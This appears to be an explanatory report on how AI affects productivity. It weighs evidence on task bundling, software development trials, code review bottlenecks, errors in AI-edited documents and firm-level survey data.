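They also give a numerical example with four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. A hard step takes 6 units by hand, and an easy step takes 8 by hand or 6 to check. The table extends the example by varying the success rate on the easy steps while keeping it at 30% on the hard ones.

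| AI success rate on each easy step | Total time, easy steps side by side | Total time, easy steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 70% | 24.2 | 28.0 |
| 80% | 21.4 | 27.0 |
| 90% | 19.4 | 25.3 |

Better AI changes nothing until its success rate passes about 61%. Above that, the firm chains the two easy steps if they are adjacent, and each further improvement saves time. If a hard step lies between them, the firm uses no AI until the rate passes 75%, and it saves less after that. Gains from better AI are therefore non-linear, and the same improvement can be worth nothing to one customer and a good deal to another whose work has the same steps in a different order.

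To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined Anthropic's Economic Index, which records what people use AI for, with human ratings of which O*NET tasks AI can do. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model order them and repeated the analysis with business processes that practitioners had documented step by step. In both datasets, AI does consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. Among workflows where AI can do the same share of steps, people use it for fewer of those steps when they are more scattered.

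These patterns fit the model, but other causes could produce some of them. Neighbouring steps often use the same software or files, which would encourage people to use AI for all of them even if checking took no time. The tests also measure where people use AI, not how much time chains save. The two datasets agree, so the language model's ordering probably didn't create the pattern.

### What holds a job together

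Over a longer period, firms can also change who does what. A job with many tasks requires someone with many skills, who is paid more. Splitting the job saves on pay but adds hand-offs, in which one person has to explain the work to another. According to Demirer and colleagues, AI can favor broad jobs by removing some of their skilled steps, or favor splitting them by making hand-offs easier.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs the firm little, so AI takes one over and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if customers don't buy much more of the product. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the firm still needs a person for the whole job, and workers keep more of the revenue.

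In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes what makes a bundle of tasks strong, or hard to separate. Firms often can't predict which tasks a customer will need, and a routine call about a bug may turn into a difficult problem with the account. A Chinese customer service firm that has used its own specialised AI model for two years still relies on people because of this unpredictability. A manager there thought constant switching between AI and human agents would cost too much. A bundle is also stronger when doing one task helps with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Liability strengthens a bundle too, because banks and regulators want to know whom to blame when a document that AI drafted and a person signed turns out to be wrong.

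A travel agent's job can contain both kinds of work. Online booking took over flight searches and ticketing, and employment in the occupation is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents charge fees to plan expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect the lowest-paid agents leaving, so it doesn't prove that those who stayed became more productive.

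Radiology is a common example of a strong bundle. The Mayo Clinic in the United States has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would make radiologists obsolete within a decade. A case study by Gong, Li and Liu describes the opposite outcome at iKang Healthcare, a Chinese company that sells medical check-ups, mostly to employers. iKang's radiologists used to read the scans taken at their own branches. AI now marks suspicious areas on every scan before a radiologist reviews it, which iKang estimates has halved reading time. The company moved most reviews to 16 regional centres and cut the number of radiologists from about 400 to 160, while still reading about 8 million images a year.

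If the radiologists had been fully busy before, halving the reading time would explain a cut to about 200. The other 40 job losses probably came from the reorganisation, which pooled work across branches, kept mostly experienced radiologists and paid them bonuses for reading more. Missed diagnoses also fell, although these are the company's own findings.

The difference from the Mayo Clinic probably comes from what iKang's radiologists did before AI arrived. They read scans one after another, and a general physician combined the results with the patient's other information and prepared the report. iKang had already separated image reading from the rest of the diagnosis, so AI could speed up nearly all of the radiologist's job. A hospital radiologist who also consults surgeons and talks to patients has a stronger bundle of tasks.

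Workers in the same occupation may also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how good workers are at different tasks and project what happens to their wages when AI automates some of those tasks. The remaining tasks become more important, so workers who are good at them gain. Moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them, with large differences within occupations. In the 2025 version, office workers who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who specialise in customers and coordination stay and earn more. These are model projections, and actual wages may differ.

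A strong bundle can also preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to supply the automated task, according to Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026). For example, a senior lawyer might keep the client and give AI the document review that a junior used to do. Research has not yet established which bundles will last, as Garicano acknowledged in July 2026 (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

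### Why average exposure misleads

Exposure indices average the exposure scores of a job's tasks. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these indices overstate job losses when tasks are complements. In the four-task example, a job with two exposed tasks would score 50%, but the worker stays and produces four times as much. Whether the firm then needs fewer workers depends on how much more its customers will buy.

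In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. Garicano reports that the United States now has 1.6 million of them, and that official projections show their number growing by 5% through 2034. The same projections show bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks declining by 6%. Clerks record transactions and reconcile accounts, tasks that a firm can easily separate, whereas accountants also interpret tax law for clients and sign audits that banks rely on.

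Averages can also be wrong in the other direction. In Demirer and colleagues' three-step example, the AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time, so an index would count that step as unexposed, but the firm gives it to AI. A radiologist at iKang would have had the same score as one at the Mayo Clinic.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas compares truck drivers, who mostly drive, with management consultants, who research, analyse, present and deal with clients. Consultants have higher exposure scores, but a machine that could drive would replace most of what a truck driver does. Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate the last task in a job than one of twenty, because they can do without the worker only when every task is automated. Suppose a firm has 200 workers who cost $100,000 a year each, and automating any task costs $10 million. Automating the last task would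 save $20 million a year and pay for itself in six months. Automating the first of twenty equal tasks would save at most $1 million a year and take at least ten years to pay for itself.

This comparison assumes that the firm still has 200 workers when it reaches the last task. If it had cut staff in proportion as it automated the other nineteen tasks, only ten workers would remain, and automating their work would save the same $1 million. The incentive to automate the last task is therefore strongest in bundled jobs, where firms couldn't cut staff along the way, or where sales grew enough to keep everyone busy.

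Exposure scores are still useful for finding jobs that AI might affect. But estimating AI companies' future revenue by adding up the wages paid for exposed tasks assumes that customers can separate all of those tasks and will pay for each one by itself.

### A procedure for a particular job

Gans suggests following an exposure score with three questions: which tasks are bottlenecks, whether workers do the remaining tasks better when automation frees their attention, and whether firms will change which tasks make up the job. The steps below turn these questions and the earlier findings into checks that a manager or analyst can make.

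1. List the tasks in the order in which people do them, with the paid hours for each, using time records or observation instead of a job description. Mark the tasks that AI can do well enough and note who would check the results. Marked tasks that follow one another are more promising than the same number scattered through the day.
2. Find out whether anyone already buys the task separately. If contractors or a specialised occupation do it, separation is cheap in at least some firms. If nobody does, look for a reason, such as legal responsibility or what people learn from doing the task.
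3. Take a hundred recent cases and ask whether someone could have identified the routine ones at the start. If not, many cases will have to pass back and forth between AI and people.
4. Give AI the task in a randomly chosen half of new cases, and compare how long the other tasks take and how many errors they contain. Count the time spent checking the AI.
5. Repeat the comparison after the firm has reorganised the work. At iKang, regional centres became practical only once AI had cut reading time.

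The trial in step 4 needs to be large. For the claims handler, a 7.5% change in the time spent on other tasks is enough to cancel or double the saving. Handling times vary greatly between claims. If their standard deviation is about as large as their average, the trial needs roughly 2,800 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5% difference. A pilot with fifty claims would probably miss it.

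If the other tasks take as long as before and are done equally well, the firm can separate the automated task, and the ceiling calculated from that task's cost share applies. If they get slower or worse, the gain is smaller than the formula predicts, and it may stay small until AI can do the related tasks too. If they improve, as scanning did at the supermarket, the formula understates the gain.

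## Checking whether faster tasks lead to more finished work

AI can speed up one task without harming the others, and the firm may still finish no more work than before. The time saved can be lost at any later stage before the product reaches a customer. Software is the best industry for tracing these savings, because AI does more of the work there than in other industries and programmers' tools record most stages automatically.

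### Adding up the stages

Making software involves specifying what a program should do, writing the code, reviewing it, testing it and releasing it to users. Suppose a new feature takes 40 hours, of which writing the code takes 30%. The table shows the hours under different assumptions about AI.

| Stage | By hand | Writing 5× faster | Writing 5× faster, review takes twice as long | Writing and testing 5× faster, review takes half as long |
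|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Write | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Review | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Test | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Release | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 30.4 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| Features per hour, compared with before | 1 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 2.06 |

If writing becomes five times faster, the same people can finish about 1.3 times as many features. Instant writing would raise this only to 1.43, the limit for a 30% cost share when σ is near zero and people move to other stages. The gain shrinks to 10% if reviewers need twice as long, perhaps because nobody on the team wrote the code and can explain it, and disappears if they need 2.6 times as long. In the last column, specifying and releasing take 12 of the remaining 19.4 hours, so speeding up writing further would hardly matter.

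The table assumes that people can move to whichever stage needs them. Suppose instead that a team writes ten changes a week and that these may be reviewed only by its two senior engineers, who together can review twelve a week. If writing becomes five times faster, the team writes 50 changes a week but finishes only twelve, a gain of 20%, and the number of unreviewed changes grows by 38 every week.

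Calendar time can shrink even less. A feature that takes 40 hours of work may take six weeks to reach customers because it waits between stages. Saving 9.6 hours of writing would then get it to them little more than a day sooner.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The fivefold speed-up is an assumption, and measuring the real one has proved difficult. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took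 19% longer when they could use it.

In screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The measured time included any revisions the developer made after a colleague's review, but not the colleague's time.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. They also knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But the developers misjudged the effect by about 40 points, which is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

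METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no change in time.

METR considers both estimates too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI cuts two of them to two hours each and leaves the rest unchanged. The true saving is 16%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures no saving. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also struggled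 to report how long each task took. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

### Code written and software released

Unlike the two trials, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked code all the way to its users. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps each project in its own repository and records every commit (a saved set of related changes), pull request (a proposal to change a project, which others can review and merge), and release (a packaged version for users).

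The researchers compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and then open a pull request. The last column is the sum of the three effects.

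| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3× |

Developers with all three tools produced 17 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases. (The match with the 1.3 in the worked example is a coincidence, since the shares of time there were assumptions.)

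Weak links don't explain the whole decline. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, so the 17-fold increase overstates the growth in useful code. The drop from 2.5 for pull requests to 1.3 for releases is harder to explain without weak links, because longer code doesn't inflate either count. Some releases may come later, though, since the effect built up gradually. The release figures also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. The effect varied by product, with Claude Code raising releases by 29% while OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's supervised agent had no detectable effect.

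The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and people may adopt new tools just when they get busier. To check for this bias, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may have caused some of that rise, so the bias could add at most roughly 23 percentage points to the estimated effects on commits.

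Demirer and his co-authors then fitted a CES formula in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If incoming work grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by

(0.75·A^r + 0.25)^(1/r), with r = −3

which corresponds to a σ of 0.25. Starting from autocomplete's 3.28-fold increase in lines, the formula gives growth factors of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for repositories and 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51, 1.36, 1.11, 1.14 and 1.10. With unlimited free code, the formula predicts 9.5% more releases instead of 9.1%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly everything that faster typing could.

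This is the closest available estimate of σ between the stages of a single process, which the studies of whole industries can't provide. It is still rough, because the researchers chose two numbers to fit five measurements using a model they call highly stylised. The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although developers who save time on writing can spend some of it on review.

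More software also doesn't mean more use. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the largest app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings went from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use.

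### Where the queue moved

Most of the agents in that study date from 2025. By late 2026 the best agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. If weak links explain the earlier results, releases should rise more as AI takes over later stages, and unfinished work should pile up at the stages that still need people.

The figures for releases fit this so far. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by 10%, while supervised agents, which also help combine changes, raised them by 20%. However, the share of the gain in commits that reached releases fell from 28% with autocomplete to 19% with agents, so the better tools also left more work unfinished. No comparable study yet covers developers who adopted the agents of late 2026.

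Agents now write code, run tests and open pull requests, and people mostly decide what to accept. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026. They reviewed 50 announcements, policies and essays about how projects were responding, and found complaints in 35 of them that reviewers could not keep up. The sample leans towards companies that sell remedies, but independent maintainers made the same complaint.

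Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* compares periods of low and high AI use at companies with 22,000 developers in total. Faros sells software that tracks engineering teams. Completed tasks rose by 34%, but the median time in review rose more than fivefold and bugs per developer rose by 54%. According to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the average time a task spends in progress more than tripled.

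In any steady process, the average number of unfinished items equals the completion rate times the average time each item takes. If the Faros figures describe the same tasks, teams finished a third more tasks but had about four times as many open at once (1.34 × 3.25). The comparison has no control group, though, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

The evidence from public projects is milder. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for people. Faros found 31% more merges without review. Both can be true, because Faros measured all pull requests inside companies, and a 31% increase could mean a rise from 10% to 13%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that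 projects merged agents' changes faster than people's on average, possibly because the changes were smaller. However, four of the five agents studied drew more comments from reviewers. Agents can therefore overwhelm reviewers with the number of changes they send, even though they don't slow every review.

Some projects have responded by accepting fewer outside contributions. Treude and Baltes report that Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser, takes code only from its own maintainers. OpenAI's project for its Codex agent accepts no outside code, on the grounds that code is fairly easy to write with Codex. These projects are now limited by the attention of people they trust rather than by the supply of code.

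Six of the 50 documents suggest that people review the instructions given to the agent, and four of those suggest doing this instead of reviewing the code it writes. Replacing code review would shorten the review queue and make specifying the work more important, as in the last column of the worked example. Nobody in the sample had tested whether any of these methods finds more defects or saves time, so it is unclear how long review will remain the weak link.

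### Errors in delegated documents

Programmers can check much of an AI's work by running it, but someone usually has to read a contract or a ledger to check it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well AI models edit such files. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and asked for pairs of edits in which the second undid the first. For example, a model would split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

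After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The best of them preserved at least 98% of the document in only 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept it intact. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code made their results slightly worse, though the researchers used only a basic setup.

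The damage compounded less evenly than the O-ring formula would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content over the first two edits. At that rate, only 72% would have survived all 20 edits, but 81% did. VentureBeat reports that about 80% of the damage across models came from rare but serious errors rather than a slow build-up of small ones. Rare errors are hard to check for. If one figure in a 200-line ledger is wrong and nobody knows which, finding it means checking all 200 lines.

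Rework can use up much of the time saved. Suppose a report takes five hours by hand, and AI drafts it in half an hour. Someone then spends an hour checking the draft, and a quarter of drafts are wrong and have to be rewritten by hand. The average report takes 2.75 hours, so the work is 1.8 times faster instead of ten times. If the checker misses one bad draft in five, 5% of all reports reach the customer with errors.

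In Laban and colleagues' simulation, nobody corrected errors between edits, so it shows the risk of unsupervised work. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the problem persisted as of July 2026. In *DocOps* (2026), a test with 210 document-editing tasks, agents did substantially worse when a task required them to keep track of many steps or preserve a document's structure.

### Why the gain survives in customer support

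In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. A 2023 version of the paper also reports that customers were more satisfied and that fewer agents left their jobs.

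The 15% rise in resolved issues is much smaller than the increases in lines of code, and half the 30% rise in software releases, but each resolved issue is finished work. The same agent usually handles a conversation from start to finish, so the work doesn't wait for a reviewer or release manager. The agent reads a suggested reply while dealing with the customer, who soon complains if the reply is wrong. When a conversation ends early, the next customer is often already waiting, so the agent can spend the saved time on more work.

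This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that routine and difficult customer calls are hard to separate. Customer support divides easily into separate conversations, and the assistant helped with each whole conversation instead of taking over part of it, so nobody had to hand the customer over.

The benefit depends on who uses the tool. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the weakest fifth of support agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth. Customers rated the strongest agents slightly lower with AI, perhaps because they gain little from the suggestions and lose time reading them.

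Faster work may also just reduce the wage bill, as with insurance claims. If agents do 15% more work per hour, 870 of them can do the work of 1,000.

### How measurement misleads

People's own estimates of saved time are usually too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that some low-value work takes so little time with AI that people start doing it.

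Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on her main work, where AI doesn't help, and ten hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 70 hours by hand. She does 100 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is 2.5 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 15 hours of her main work, her output is worth just 1.13 times as much as before.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of people invited by e-mail replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

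Counting lines of code or closed tickets is no safer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though the AI slowed them down. Ticket counts rise if a team splits the same job into smaller pieces. Records of review are also becoming less reliable. Developers who use Delta, a tool from the software company Zed, review changes in conversation with an AI agent, which leaves no comments on a pull request. A carefully reviewed change could therefore look unreviewed in GitHub data.

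Saving time on a task can also fail to produce more finished work. A developer who finishes early may start a prototype that the firm never releases, or write changes that nobody has time to review. Adding up the hours saved on each task would count all of that time as a gain. These totals are even less reliable when developers run several agents at once, because the same hour may be counted under several tasks.

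A better measure is finished work per paid hour, counting the hours of everyone involved, including reviewers and those who fix errors later. Suppose a team of ten released eight features a month in 1,600 hours, and with AI it releases nine in the same time. Output rises by 12.5%, but if another team spends 80 extra hours a month fixing faults in those features, output per hour rises by about 7%. The count should run for several months, because faults can take that long to appear.

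## Checking whether adoption raises a firm's sales and profits

When a team finishes more work per paid hour, its firm's profits rise only if customers buy the extra work or pay more for better work, or if the firm does the same amount of work with fewer people. Meanwhile, competitors may be making the same savings and cutting their prices.

### How a lower price changes revenue

The price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon), measures how customers respond to prices, whereas σ describes how tasks combine inside the firm. It is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, then

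quantity sold = A × p^(−ε), and revenue = A × p^(1−ε)

where p is the price and A reflects the size of the market. A 10% price cut has these effects:

| ε | Quantity sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5% | −5% |
| 1 | +11% | no change |
| 2 | +23% | +11% |

Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, that AI cuts the labour in each unit by 10%, and that competition pushes the price down by 10%. Output per worker rises by 11%, but revenue per employee stays the same in every row of the table because the firm's workforce and revenue change by the same percentage. An analyst who saw only the firm's accounts would conclude that AI had no effect, although customers now pay 10% less.

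A single firm usually faces a higher ε than its whole industry does. Drivers will switch insurers to save money but won't buy a second policy just because policies have become cheaper. An insurer that cuts its price alone therefore wins customers from the others, but if all insurers cut their prices, the industry's revenue falls. Values of ε below 1 describe industries rather than firms that can set their own prices, because a firm facing such a low ε could raise its price, sell less and earn more.

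The claims handler's 7% saving has a much smaller effect on the insurer's sales. Assuming that handling claims makes up 10% of the price of a policy, the insurer can cut the price by 0.7%. If it does and ε is 2, its revenue rises by about 0.7%. If all insurers do the same and ε for the industry is 0.5, their revenue falls by about 0.35%.

### Cutting costs, selling more and improving quality

A firm can use the same saving in several ways. Suppose a firm has revenue of $10 million, 100 employees who cost $60,000 each, and $3 million of other costs. AI tools costing $100,000 a year let 90 people do the work of 100.

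| What happens | Revenue | Employees | Profit | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10.0m | 100 | $1.0m | $100,000 |
| The saved time goes unused | $10.0m | 100 | $0.9m | $100,000 |
| The firm cuts staff and keeps its price | $10.0m | 90 | $1.5m | $111,000 |
| It sells 11% more at the old price | $11.1m | 100 | $1.7m | $111,000 |
| It improves quality and charges 5% more | $10.5m | 100 | $1.4m | $105,000 |
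| It cuts staff, but rivals do too and the price falls 5% | $9.5m | 90 | $1.0m | $106,000 |

(In the fourth row, other costs rise in proportion to sales.) Revenue per employee can rise by the same amount whether the firm cuts staff or sells more, but only selling more adds to output. Better quality may not affect sales if customers are happier but pay the same price.

In the last row, AI has added nothing to the firm's profit, but giving it up would cut that profit to $0.5 million, because the firm would need 100 people and would still have to accept the lower price. Firms may therefore keep paying for AI long after competition has removed any visible return on it.

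When one firm saves money by using AI, another can also lose a sale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% reported that it had not affected their sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%. If firms without AI gained nothing, the average gain among firms using it was about 0.4%.

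The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times as much. They expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so each would account for roughly half of the gain. Their past forecasts of ordinary sales growth had been accurate on average, but they had no such record for forecasts of AI's effects.

These averages depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Executives chose between a small effect (under 5%), a large one (over 5%) and none. Yotzov and colleagues explain in a later presentation that they counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small gain and 12% a large one, which averages about 1.5% across all firms before subtracting the losses that a few expected. If the firms expecting large gains had 20% in mind, the average would be about 2.9% instead of 1.4%. The survey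 is therefore better evidence that most firms had gained nothing than of how much the most successful ones had gained.

The question was about the volume of sales per employee, so a price cut shouldn't hide a gain, as it does in the accounts. But some executives may have answered with revenue in mind.

A more recent British estimate comes from the Bank of England's November 2026 report on the economy, quoted in Heaton's *Half a per cent in three years* (2026). Firms on the Bank's panel put AI's contribution to productivity at around 0.5% over three years, compared with no more than 0.29% in the earlier survey. The estimate has grown quickly but still amounts to only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024.

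Estimates of how many firms use AI vary even more. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 5% of businesses used it in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025, while Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives found 78% in the United States. Part of the gap arises because the executive survey gives large employers more weight. Giving them more weight in the Census figure for February 2024 raises it from 5% to 9%. The executive survey also counted robots and older machine learning, and only 41% of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text. Dividing a productivity gain by the wrong adoption rate could make AI's effect on the firms using it look several times too large or too small.

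Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, how much AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a gain in revenue per employee of 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026. But when asked directly about output per worker, the executives reported a gain already close to 1.8% for 2025.

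Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that haven't yet raised sales. Lower prices could also explain part of it, since they can keep revenue per worker flat even as output per worker rises. Overestimates of saved time, which were common among programmers, may have contributed too.

Among firms in the same survey that invested in AI, those that called developing or improving products a very important reason had gains in revenue per employee about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2025 than those that did not. The difference was the same for firms that called reaching or serving customers a very important reason. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs did not have clearly larger gains. These motives explain little of the variation between firms, and firms with growing sales may simply be more likely to launch products. Still, the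 pattern suggests that early gains come more from selling something new than from doing the old work more cheaply.

### What accounts and official records show

Company accounts don't rely on executives' guesses, but small effects are hard to detect in them. Suppose growth in sales per employee has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across firms, and AI adds half a point. A study would need about 14,000 firms with AI and 14,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI added ten points, the study would need only about 35 of each.

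*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies that used AI more deeply between 2016 and 2025 did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. One possible reason is that AI appeals more to companies with less productive employees. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of firm data, cites a finding by Yu and colleagues that only 11% of S&P 500 firms had AI deeply integrated in their business processes.

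Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so comparing users with non-users can also show a gain that AI didn't cause. If AI users were 20% more productive than other firms before adopting it and are now 21% more productive, this comparison would credit AI with a 21% gain instead of about 1%. According to a literature review in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), Calvino and Fontanelli found that French AI users were more productive largely because productive firms chose to adopt AI, except among firms that developed it themselves.

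The most favourable recent evidence also concerns firms with their own AI staff. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. In firms where that share grew one standard deviation faster, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, or about one point a year (summarised in Long, 2026, *Fact of the Week*). Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and the pandemic did not explain the difference.

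Babina and colleagues found no such relationship in the previous decade. They trace the recent gains to knowledge a firm builds up about its way of working, which they call organisation capital. About 58% of AI jobs involved building it, compared with 31% of other jobs. But this was not an experiment, so something else, such as better management, could have led firms both to hire AI specialists and to grow.

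A firm that employs AI specialists is also different from one that buys chatbot subscriptions. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that measures of AI capture different activities and can lead to different conclusions. AI companies mostly sell to firms that buy AI rather than build it, and the evidence of higher sales is weaker for those firms.

Danish evidence is similar. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and employment. Yotzov and colleagues summarise the result as near-zero effects of chatbots on earnings and employment as of 2024, for both workers and workplaces. This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet led Danish employers to hire or dismiss many people. It is weaker evidence on productivity, because firms that became more productive might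 have cut prices and sold enough more to keep all their workers.

Comparisons between firms can also overstate an industry's gain. If AI helps half of the firms raise their sales by 2%, all taken from the other half, the adopters' sales grow four percentage points more than their rivals', but the industry's total sales don't change. An AI company can earn money by selling to firms that compete this way, but it can't count on its customers' markets to grow.

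### An experiment with 515 startups

A firm may gain little from AI because AI can't do more of its work, or because nobody there has worked out how to use it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested the second possibility directly in a field experiment that randomly divided 515 startups in a three-month programme run by the business school INSEAD. About half the startups already had a product and paying customers.

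In the experiment Buteau describes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, all the startups received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, three hours of technical training a week, and a weekly one-hour workshop. Only the workshop's content differed between the two groups. The 260 firms in the control group learned standard entrepreneurship, such as how to identify customers. The 255 firms in the treatment group studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. For example, Gamma had a single product manager releasing features without an engineering team, and FazeShift had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

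| Outcome | Treated firms compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI discovered | 2.7 more per firm (44%) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Share that launched a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Share that gained paying customers | 11 percentage points higher (18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

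Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, but the treated firms used it more for developing products, planning strategy and automating sequences of work. Since both groups had the same tools and technical training, the result shows that many firms could earn more from existing AI if they knew where to use it. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that replaced its chain of dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and collections with linked AI modules. A firm that only sped up one task at a time would miss this kind of change.

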